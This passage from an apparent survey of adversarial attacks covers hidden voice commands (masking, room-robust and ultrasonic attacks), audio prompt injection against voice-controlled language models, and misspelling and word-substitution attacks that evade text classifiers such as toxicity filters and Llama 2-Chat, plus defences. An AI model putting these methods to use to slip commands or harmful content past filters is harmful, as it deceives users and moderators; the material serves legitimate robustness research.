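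Every clip in the survey contained a command, so the results do not show how many people would have called an unmodified song abnormal. In later tests, Yuan and colleagues broadcast a song over FM radio, and phones using iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser, transcribed "open the door" from it.

### Covered by a louder sound

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 encoders rely on this effect. For each moment and frequency band, they estimate how loud a sound must be for people to hear it over the rest of the recording, then discard detail below that threshold.

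In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used the same thresholds to decide where to add a perturbation. They objected that Carlini and Wagner had borrowed their limit on the perturbation from image attacks, and that this limit ignored what human hearing is sensitive to.

Suppose that at some moment a recording masks sounds of up to 45 decibels near 1,000 hertz but only up to 10 decibels near 4,000 hertz (the numbers are invented). A 30-decibel perturbation would then be inaudible near 1,000 hertz but audible near 4,000. A cap on the perturbation's largest sample doesn't take frequency into account. If the cap is low enough to hide the perturbation near 4,000 hertz, it also rules out most of the range of loudness that would be inaudible near 1,000.

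Schönherr and colleagues replaced the single cap with one for every time t and frequency k:

D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) + λ

D is the level of the change in decibels, H is the hearing threshold computed from the original recording, and λ is how far D may exceed H. The attack follows the gradient as usual but takes smaller steps at times and frequencies where the change is close to its limit. It also searches for the alignment between the recording and the target sentence that needs the least change.

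They attacked Kaldi with 100 random pairs of speech clips and target sentences, and 100 more with music. The best result, 98% exact matches, came from speech with λ at 40 decibels, which permits 100 times the threshold amplitude. The least successful setting, music with no allowance above the thresholds, still produced 91%. The attack used little of the 40-decibel allowance. In a related experiment with the same λ, the excess over the thresholds averaged 6.5 decibels, compared with 10.1 when the attack did not use the thresholds.

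In one of two listening tests, Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people type what they heard in original and attacked speech. The word error rates were almost identical, 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody picked up the hidden sentence. Nobody recognised any speech even when the perturbation was played alone. This shows that the command was unintelligible and the original words were still clear, but the test did not measure how much noise listeners heard.

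The other test measured sound quality. Thirty people, three of whom the researchers later excluded, compared versions of nine clips with the original and rated each version from 0 to 100. Versions made with hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than those made without, but listeners usually still preferred the original. The exception was a recording of birdsong. Many listeners rated its attacked versions above 80, close to the original. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim would not have the original to compare with the attacked version.

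The signal-to-noise ratio was a poor guide to these ratings. Clips made with no allowance had a lower ratio, meaning more noise, than clips made with 20 decibels of allowance (19.4 dB against 21.8 dB). Yet their noise exceeded the hearing thresholds by less, and listeners rated them slightly higher on average.

Such measures still have uses. Anyone can compute them without recruiting listeners, and Schönherr and colleagues themselves used the signal-to-noise ratio to compare their attack with *CommanderSong*. A norm also helps the search. Qin and colleagues found it hard to optimise for masking directly, so their attack on Lingvo, a neural recogniser, first looks for a small perturbation under an ℓ∞ cap. It then removes the cap and minimises

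the average over frequencies k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p is the level of the perturbation and θ the masking threshold. A frequency adds nothing to this penalty once the perturbation there is below the threshold, however loud it is in absolute terms.

The attack produced the exact target for all 1,000 clips. Qin and colleagues then gave online listeners three increasingly difficult tasks. The table compares their answers for clips made with masking and clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

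| Task | Untouched clip | With masking | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picks the original from a pair | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Calls a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Whether the masked perturbation counts as imperceptible depends on the listening task. When people heard one clip in isolation, which is closest to a victim's situation, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But people who could compare two clips often heard a difference.

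### Adding the room

A microphone in a room picks up the sound from the loudspeaker and its echoes from the walls and furniture. Researchers describe this effect with a room impulse response, the sound that the microphone would record if the loudspeaker made a single click. Combining this response with a clip through a mathematical operation called convolution predicts how the clip will sound in that room.

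Qin and colleagues simulated playback in 100 rooms, and neither their own masked clips nor Carlini and Wagner's ever produced the target sentence. They then optimised the perturbation over many randomly generated rooms, so that it did not depend on one pattern of echoes. This raised the success rate to 63%, but every listener heard noise. Adding the masking penalty back lowered the rate to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise 83% of the time.

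Participants heard noise in untouched clips only 6% of the time, compared with 19% in the previous study. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner by comparison. Listening-test percentages therefore depend partly on what else the participants heard, which makes them hard to compare across papers.

Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *IMPERIO*, tested the same idea in real rooms, again against Kaldi. They made 20 clips for each setting, played each usable clip five times and counted the clips that Kaldi transcribed exactly as intended. In their laboratory, the best setting without hearing thresholds gave five successes, and the best with them gave two. One clip made without thresholds worked in an office when played from a loudspeaker outside the open door.

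The attacker did not need to know the room. On speech, clips optimised for random rooms had a word error rate of 42% against the target sentence, compared with 65% for clips optimised for rooms like the laboratory. The researchers argue that a low success rate is enough because an attacker can make many clips and choose the ones that work. This argument is reasonable if the attacker can test clips beforehand, but a clip that needs several attempts gives people more chances to notice it.

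Both methods start with a working clip or attack, then add masking as a constraint. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) instead accounts for masking and room echoes from the start when generating the clip, using a neural network to create new room responses as the optimisation runs.

### Outside the range of hearing

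People hear frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 hertz, and children hear the top of that range best. Microphones in phones and smart speakers also respond to higher frequencies, called ultrasound. Filters in the device should remove these before the recogniser receives the signal.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) got around the filters by varying the strength of an ultrasonic tone to match the waveform of a spoken command. The attack works because a real microphone's output is not exactly proportional to its input. This nonlinearity creates new frequencies, including the differences between those in the original sound. Two tones at 30,000 and 32,000 hertz, for example, produce a faint third tone at 2,000 hertz. In the same way, the microphone reconstructs the spoken command at ordinary frequencies, which the filters let through.

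The recogniser receives a clear command and transcribes it correctly, so making the neural network more robust would not help. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device with seven recognisers, including Siri and Alexa, and got commands through on nearly all of them. The attack's range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres and differed even between phones with the same recogniser, because it depended on the microphone and its circuits.

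Zhang and colleagues based their claim of inaudibility on the 20,000-hertz upper limit of human hearing, and they avoided carrier frequencies just below it, which children might hear. Playback equipment can still make the commands audible. When they used a phone to send the commands at 20,000 and 21,000 hertz, some of the sound leaked into the audible range and resembled crickets. Manufacturers can remove the weakness by fitting microphones that suppress ultrasound, and the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well.

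*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) applies a similar idea to voice-controlled language models. It uses near-ultrasonic sound to deliver prompts that make the models produce harmful output, and includes a user study of whether people perceive the sound.

### How reviewers sorted the attacks

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on speech systems, divides attack audio into three classes: inaudible, noise and clean. "Clean" covers any audio that sounds normal to people but contains a hidden command, so it includes both songs that many listeners found abnormal and masked speech that they could barely tell from the original.

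Of the 18 attacks in their table, 12 are clean, and only three of those work through the air, compared with five of the other six. The table lists the sixth, the white-box attack from *Hidden Voice Commands*, as working only from a file, although Carlini and colleagues had played it through a loudspeaker. Most attacks that worked through the air therefore either did not sound normal or used a channel that people cannot hear.

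*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) covers only weaknesses in the recogniser itself, not attacks that exploit hardware. It therefore excludes ultrasonic commands, even though they come closest to being literally imperceptible.

### Listener tests for audio language models

Audio language models take sound as input and can answer questions about it or follow spoken instructions. Researchers who attack them in 2025 and 2026 still define concealment in several ways. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shapes the perturbation to resemble natural echoes. It measures stealth with the signal-to-noise ratio and the mel-cepstral distance, which compares two recordings using features modelled on human hearing. Zhang and colleagues used that distance in 2017 to check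 whether a recogniser would still understand their commands, so a low value does not alone mean that people hear no difference.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports a test in which five people listened to 66 attacked clips, each containing a harmless phrase, and identified the phrase every time. Like the 2018 transcription test, this shows that the original speech remained clear, but not whether the listeners heard anything added to it.

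*GhostPrefix* (2026) comes closer to the question *CommanderSong* raised. To disrupt the recogniser, the attack plays a short sound before a person speaks. Twenty participants heard these sounds mixed with traffic noise, alarms and door knocks, and the researchers told them that all the clips were recordings of everyday life. An attack can pass such a test at any volume if it sounds like something people expect to hear.

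*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between noticing added speech and understanding it. The attack adds misleading speech to a video's soundtrack before a model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answers questions about the video. Sixteen people rated the same kind of added speech at seven volumes, three of which appear below.

| Volume of the added speech | Ratings that noticed it | Ratings that understood every word | Attack success rate |
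|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

With the speech muted, the model still gave the answers that counted as successes 18.3% of the time, so the quietest audible setting added only 3.6 percentage points. At a volume of 0.25, the speech added 14 points. Listeners reported hearing a voice in most ratings at that volume, but almost none of them understood all the words. An attacker who only needs the words to be unclear can therefore use a much stronger attack than one who needs the voice to go unnoticed.

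## Changing characters to fool text classifiers

In early 2017, Google and Jigsaw released Perspective, a service that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its website let anyone type in a phrase and see its score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic phrases from the website and misspelled the insults in them until the scores fell. Five of their edits appear below, with the score of the whole phrase before and after.

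| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" to "idiiot" | 84% | 20% |
| "stupid" to "st.upid" | 86% | 2% |
| "stupid" to "stuipd" | 89% | 17% |
| "moron" to "mo.ron" | 80% | 13% |
| "Screw" to "S c r e w" | 79% | 17% |

A misspelling that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. The filter handled random misspellings somewhat better.

Anyone who reads "st.upid" sees the dot and still understands the insult. Apart from tricks such as invisible Unicode characters, changes like this are visible to readers. They don't need to be hidden, because the attacker wants people to understand the words that the filter misses.

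### Using a gradient to choose a letter

Trial and error is slow on a long text, but FGSM can't replace it directly because text is made of discrete symbols. A character-level classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet, where the character's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. In an alphabet of a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0). An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 might turn this into (0.1, 0.9, −0.1), which doesn't represent any letter, and the nearest letter is still b.

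In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) instead tried applying FGSM to word vectors and substituting the nearest real word. This fooled film-review classifiers only 25% to 41% of the time.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient but considered only steps that end at a real character. Replacing symbol a with symbol b at some position corresponds to a flip vector v, which has −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b and 0 everywhere else. The estimated change in the loss J is the gradient multiplied by this vector:

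∇J · v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

Suppose the gradient entries for the last letter of "mood" are 0.3 for d, 0.5 for t and 1.6 for P (the numbers are invented). Changing d to t should then raise the loss by 0.2, and changing d to P by 1.3. HotFlip estimates this increase for every symbol at every position and picks the change with the largest estimate. In one news story about a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

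The estimate saves a lot of computation. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, trying every flip takes about 200 × 70 = 14,000 forward passes. HotFlip needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, which contains an entry for every symbol at every position. It then estimates the effect of each flip by subtracting the current symbol's entry from the new symbol's.

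The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a flip moves a distance of √2 from one one-hot vector to another. HotFlip therefore computes a new gradient after each edit.

The attack treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips within a word, which has padding at the end. To turn "you" into "yoTu", it flips u to T and the next padding character to u. To turn "actor" into "actr", it flips o to r and the final r to padding. It adds up the estimates for the N flips in a chain and divides the total by √(2N), the length of the combined vector, so that a long chain doesn't score higher just because it has more flips.

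HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. At each step, it computes a gradient for each of the b most promising altered texts, extends them by one edit and keeps the best b results. It ranks them by the sum of their estimated gains. With b = 10 and 20 edits, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, whereas computing the exact loss for every candidate would take about 2.8 million forward passes. Researchers later used the same kind of estimate to search for jailbreak prompts.

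### Typos that people can read past

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news stories in four categories: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The attack could change at most 10% of the characters in a story. It could not turn a word into another word in the classifier's vocabulary, which ruled out edits such as "hired" to "fired".

HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9. When the threshold was 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character story.

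For flips, the 10% cap is an ℓ0 budget. The ℓ0 norm suits insertions less well, because one letter added at the start of a word shifts all the others and so counts as a change at every position. Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

Neither number shows whether people can still read the text, so Ebrahimi and colleagues asked online workers to classify 600 stories, half of them attacked. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the attacked ones. The changes could be noticeable as long as the text stayed legible, and the researchers tested whether the correct label had survived instead of assuming it. The test was fairly easy to pass, though, because a reader can usually tell that a story is about sport even if one word in it is unreadable. The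 researchers needed stricter rules to preserve the meaning when they flipped whole words instead of characters.

They also compared ways of training the classifier to resist the attack. The table gives the classifier's error rate on unaltered stories and the success rate of an attacker limited to flips.

| Training | Error without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
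| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With gradient-based noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real altered text worked better than adding noise that didn't correspond to any text. But the attacker still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, partly because the training used a weaker attack. To save time, that attack made all its flips at once from a single gradient, while the one used in the test relied on beam search. Researchers have continued to train without altered text. The 2025 survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes a system for recognising names that adds a gradient-based perturbation to its training loss instead of training on misspelled examples.

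### Attacking without the gradient

An attacker who can only query a classifier has to find the important words some other way. DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, gives each word or character a score based on the classifier's output. One version replaces a word with the classifier's "unknown" token and measures how much the output changes. Another compares the end of the text with and without the word:

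score of word i = F(word i to the end) − F(word i + 1 to the end)

The attack scores each word by taking the classifier's score for the label on the text from that word to the end, then subtracting its score on the text after that word. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", if "favorite restaurant" scores 0.95 as positive and "restaurant" alone scores 0.55 (invented numbers), then "favorite" scores 0.40. The attack misspells the highest-scoring words first by swapping two letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one.

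It hardly matters which misspelling an attacker uses against a word-level classifier, because almost any typo turns the word into "unknown". There are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters, and a dictionary typically has no more than 50,000 words. This can also make the attack work better in one direction than the other. In the Enron collection of emails, 70% of unknown words appeared in spam, so misspellings were better at making ordinary mail look like spam than at hiding spam.

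With up to 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug lowered accuracy across eight datasets by an average of 68% on a word-level network and 48% on a character-level one. These drops are relative to the original accuracy. On AG's News, for example, the word-level network's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, a drop of 76%. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered accuracy by only 7% on average.

The budget of 30 was generous for AG's News, where stories averaged about 41 words, because it let the attack misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an average story. In one altered email, "texas gas system to the carthage" became "texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage". Gao and colleagues believed that most readers could understand their examples, but they based this on psychology research about scrambled words. They also argued that the image definition x + δ cannot apply directly to text, yet later defended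 their examples as meeting it.

TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, uses fewer edits. It first finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then the most important words in them. For each word, it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike or one from a neighbouring key (such as 0 for o), and substituting a word with a similar meaning. It keeps the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, as measured by a separate neural network that represents the meaning of sentences.

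Li and colleagues tested both attacks on commercial services, with DeepWordBug set to change 10% of the words. The first three rows are for film reviews and the last is for toxic comments.

| Service | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
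| Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |

They then showed people 500 original and 500 altered texts. The readers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. When asked to mark anything suspicious, the readers found 30% of the attack's edits, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts. Visible edits can therefore go unnoticed, especially in text that already has mistakes. Readers most easily spotted spaces inserted into words.

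### Ordinary typos in machine translation

Spelling mistakes also occur without an attacker. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) collected real errors from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing. In texts to be translated, they replaced every word for which they had a recorded error with such an error. They also made synthetic errors by swapping two letters in each word, scrambling words, or replacing one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key.

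The table shows BLEU scores for three systems that translate German into English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Clean text | Swapped letters | Neighbouring keys | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

A German speaker easily translated a scrambled passage that all three systems failed on. Real errors seem less harmful than synthetic ones in the table partly because they affected only about 40% of the words, though that is still far more than in most writing. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, found that errors in 2.4% of German words lowered their system's score only from 34.2 to 32.7. Attacks such as HotFlip do much more damage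 with a few typos because the attacker chooses where to put them.

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on one kind of error gave little protection against others. charCNN scored only 15.6 on real errors after training on scrambled words and neighbouring-key typos. It scored 34.6 when trained on real errors, but its score on clean text dropped to 25.8.

Karpukhin and colleagues had more success with synthetic errors. They trained their system on random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, which raised its score on heavily misspelled German from 12.5 to 23.3 and lowered its score on clean text by less than one point. Leaving out the deletions lowered the score on misspelled text to 15.0. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that about a third of a small sample of real German errors were missing letters, which none of their synthetic errors imitated. The training made no clear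 difference on Reddit posts, where slang and new words are more common problems than typos.

### Correcting the spelling first

Hosseini and colleagues had suggested putting a spell checker in front of Perspective, though they warned it might cause more false alarms. Off-the-shelf checkers help only partly. Google's spell checker raised Google Translate's score on misspelled German from 18.6 to 25.0, still well below its 38.7 on clean text. On Czech, it made the score slightly worse because many misspellings had several plausible corrections. In Gao and colleagues' tests on AG's News, an autocorrector raised a classifier's accuracy from 12% to 75% when the attack substituted one letter per word, but only from 14% to 34% when it deleted two. A Microsoft spell checker cut TextBugger's success rate from 100% to 32% against Azure and from 60% to 36% against Perspective.

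Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a network to correct misspelled words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the representation. It also uses the surrounding words to guess the intended word.

They tested this with BERT, a language model from Google, on positive and negative film reviews. The attacker could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and tried every permitted edit.

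| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Off-the-shelf spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser, with a larger one as backup | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser, replacing unknown words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version with a backup made fewer errors in recovering words (6.9% against 10.6%) but protected BERT less. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different outputs an attacker can produce. If every unrecognised misspelling becomes "a", the attacker gains nothing by trying more misspellings. For the same reason, a word-level classifier that turns all typos into "unknown" was harder to attack than a character-level one. A single edit cut the word-level classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59% and the character-level one's from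 70% to 33%. BERT, which splits words into pieces, was about as vulnerable as the character-level classifier.

In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues took this idea further by grouping words that share possible typos and giving each group a single code, which the classifier received instead of the words. For example, "aet" could be a typo of "at" or "abet", so it gets the code of the more common word, "at". The classifier loses some distinctions between words, but the possible misspellings of a sentence produce only a few different encodings, so the researchers could check them all. Across six tasks, BERT with these codes averaged 71.3% accuracy against every permitted combination of typos, with up to one typo per word. With Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, it averaged 35.3% against a weaker attack that did not try every combination.

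Both defences depend on rules about which typos an attacker may make. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the defences without those rules. Their attack, Charmer, puts a test character at each position to find the 20 positions where an edit would raise the loss most. It then tries every symbol at those positions, keeps the best edit and repeats. The table shows its success rate on film reviews when they lifted one rule at a time.

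| Rule lifted | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave the last letter alone | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Leave the first letter alone | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |

With no rules, the attack always succeeded. The lowercase rule excludes one of the simplest known attacks, the dot used in 2017 to turn "stupid" into "st.upid". The rules about first and last letters come from a popular claim about how people read scrambled words, but Belinkov and Bisk found no evidence that people need those letters to stay in place to understand a word.

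### Character edits against a language model

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. They put each text into a classification prompt and used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. To save time, they limited Charmer to one position at each step.

| Task | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Charmer success | Charmer's average edits |
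|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 50.8% | 41.9% | 95.5% | 2.6 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 49.9% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 2.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 51.0% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 1.7 |

Some of these successes may not be real errors by the model. An attack can turn one word into another while keeping the edit distance small, and in the third task a single different word can change the correct answer. The researchers used the same kind of sentence network as TextBugger to check that the altered texts stayed similar to the originals.

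They consider adversarial training a more promising defence than correcting typos. In their tests on BERT, training on Charmer's edits cut the success rate of one-character attacks from 64% to 20%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92% to 87%. This training gave no protection against attacks that replace whole words, which still succeeded 95% of the time. Training against word replacements made BERT slightly more vulnerable to typos.

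## Replacing words and rephrasing sentences

A misspelled word is usually still readable, but a replaced word can change the meaning of a sentence. In "this was a good movie", an attacker can change one word by replacing "good" with either "great" or "bad". If a classifier then switches its label from positive to negative, it has made a mistake only if the new word is "great". Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, describe an attacker who changes "she" to "he" to fool a program that identifies gender, although the program is right to change its answer.

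With images, researchers relied on a small ε to keep the correct label unchanged. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't ensure this in text, because changing even one word can reverse the correct label. Attackers therefore needed a separate rule that each replacement preserve the meaning, and a way to check this automatically.

### Attacks with no meaning rule, and with a strict one

An early attack on text had no such rule. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and represented each word by 128 numbers. For a given word, they computed whether each number should go up or down to make the current label less likely, which is the same information FGSM uses. They then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose numbers differed from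 the original word's in the directions that best matched those they had computed. They replaced the original with that word and repeated the process with other words until the label changed.

The attack succeeded on all 2,000 reviews in the training set, changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06. The network had labelled all of these reviews correctly before the attack, but it was right on only 78% of new reviews. In one review, the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", producing "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but the method doesn't guarantee this and could equally well replace "terrible" with "excellent". Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

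Ebrahimi and colleagues went to the other extreme when they adapted HotFlip, their character-flipping attack, to whole words. They allowed a replacement only if it met these conditions:

- The two words' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.
- Both words were the same part of speech.
- The original was not a stop word, such as "the" or "of", and the replacement was not another form of the same word.

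With these rules and at most two replacements, HotFlip fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In some of the 41, the attack strengthened a compliment in a negative review, which made the classifier more likely to label the review positive. One reviewer had called "Enigma" a good name for an unapproachable film, and the attack changed "good" to "terrific". Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

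### Breeding altered texts

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, found many more by allowing more replacements and searching for combinations that work together. Their attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities. The basic operation replaces one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close substitutes and skipping common articles and prepositions.
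2. Look up the eight nearest words in a table of word vectors and discard any at a distance of more than 0.5.
3. Use a language model to rank the remaining candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Try each of these on the classifier and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

Step 2 would fail with ordinary word vectors, which put "good" close to "bad" because they appear in similar sentences. The researchers therefore used vectors adjusted by "counter-fitting", which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

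A genetic algorithm then combines the replacements. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one replaced word. If the copy with the highest probability for the target label has crossed over to that label, the attack is finished. Otherwise, the algorithm builds the next generation as follows:

- **Selection:** It keeps the best copy and draws pairs of parents for the other 59, choosing copies in proportion to their probability for the target label.
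- **Crossover:** Each child takes every word at random from one parent or the other. If one parent has changed "terrible" to "horrific" and the other has changed "kids" to "youngsters", a quarter of their children will have both changes.
- **Mutation:** The algorithm replaces one more word in each child, using the four steps above.

The attack gives up after 20 generations, by which time it may have sent the classifier about 5,000 queries.

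Alzantot and colleagues tested this on film reviews and on textual entailment. In the entailment task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the hypothesis, and tried to switch the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse.

| | Success rate | Words changed, on average | Most words the attacker could change |
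|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one replacement after another | 52% | 19% | 20% |
| Film reviews, genetic algorithm | 97% | 14.7% | 20% |
| Entailment, genetic algorithm | 70% | 23% | 25% |

The two percentage caps allow very different numbers of changes. Hypotheses averaged nine words, so the 25% cap allowed two changes. The researchers cut reviews to 100 words, so the 20% cap allowed twenty. If every word had four acceptable substitutes, there would be 36 × 4² = 576 ways to change exactly two words out of nine, but about 6 × 10³² ways to change twenty out of 100. This helps explain why the attack succeeded more often on reviews. The percentage of words changed is therefore a poor measure for comparing attacks on texts of different lengths.

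The distance limit of 0.5 in step 2 is a form of norm budget. It caps how far each word vector may move, and the new vector must also belong to a real word. Defenders still use this kind of limit. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a Euclidean distance, then tries to guarantee that no combination of synonym substitutions changes the label.

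### What readers made of the altered reviews

In one negative review, the attack turned "terrible acting, terrible plot" into "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made three other changes. The classifier went from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% in "positive", although the review was, if anything, harsher.

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers did not label unaltered reviews for comparison. In a later test by Zang and colleagues, people labeling shorter, unaltered reviews matched the recorded label only 90% of the time. The replacements may therefore have caused little or no confusion about whether a review was positive.

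The attack preserved the reviews' labels much better than their text. The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, slightly on the similar side of the 2.5 midpoint. The researchers called the perceived difference small, but a change that nobody noticed would have scored close to 1.

A long review is also an easy test, because it usually expresses the reviewer's opinion several times. The study did not cover entailment, where one word can determine the answer. In one entailment example, the premise described a runner striving for the finish line, and the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis. The model then chose "contradicts", which is clearly wrong, but other replacements in such short sentences could make the model's new answer correct.

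### Training on altered reviews

Alzantot and colleagues tried to defend the review classifier by adding 1,000 altered reviews to its 25,000 training reviews and retraining it from scratch. The new classifier labelled nearly all of those 1,000 correctly, but on test reviews it was no more robust than before. The researchers took this as a sign of how diverse their adversarial examples were. The defence was also a weak form of adversarial training, because the altered reviews made up only 4% of the training data and the researchers had generated them once, against the old classifier, instead of throughout training.

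Zang and colleagues added a larger share of altered reviews, equal to 10% of the training set, which lowered the success rate of their own attack slightly, from 93.8% to about 91%. When they used only altered reviews that people had confirmed still deserved the original label, the rate fell to about 89.5%. If a replacement changes a review's meaning, training on the original label can teach the classifier a mistake.

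### Trading meaning for success

The attack by Zang and colleagues finds substitutes in HowNet, a dictionary that describes each sense of a word using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same description as a sense of the other. This gave about 11 substitutes per word in short film reviews, compared with about three from Alzantot and colleagues' method. To search for a combination of substitutes, the attack keeps 60 altered copies of the text and moves each one at random towards the best version it has reached and the best that any copy has reached.

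On full-length film reviews, it fooled BERT 98.7% of the time and changed 3.7% of the words. The older genetic attack fooled BERT 87.5% of the time and changed 7.4%. The table shows results on SST-2, the collection of short reviews from which HotFlip produced its 41 examples. The last column estimates how often an attack both fooled BERT and kept the label, by multiplying the first two columns.

| Attack on BERT | Success rate | People still give the original label | Both |
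|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| Genetic attack with looser limits on substitutes | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |
| HowNet attack | 91.2% | 72.0% | 66% |

Loosening the limits on distance and context raised the genetic attack's success rate by 17 percentage points but did not raise the estimated share of valid successes. Against a recurrent network, the same change raised that share from about 44% to 54%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for acceptable replacements.

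HowNet's rule allows loose substitutes, including "pizza" and "popcorn" for "pie". Either would change what a film review describes without changing the reviewer's opinion of the film. That may be acceptable for a sentiment classifier but would be a factual error in a question-answering system.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

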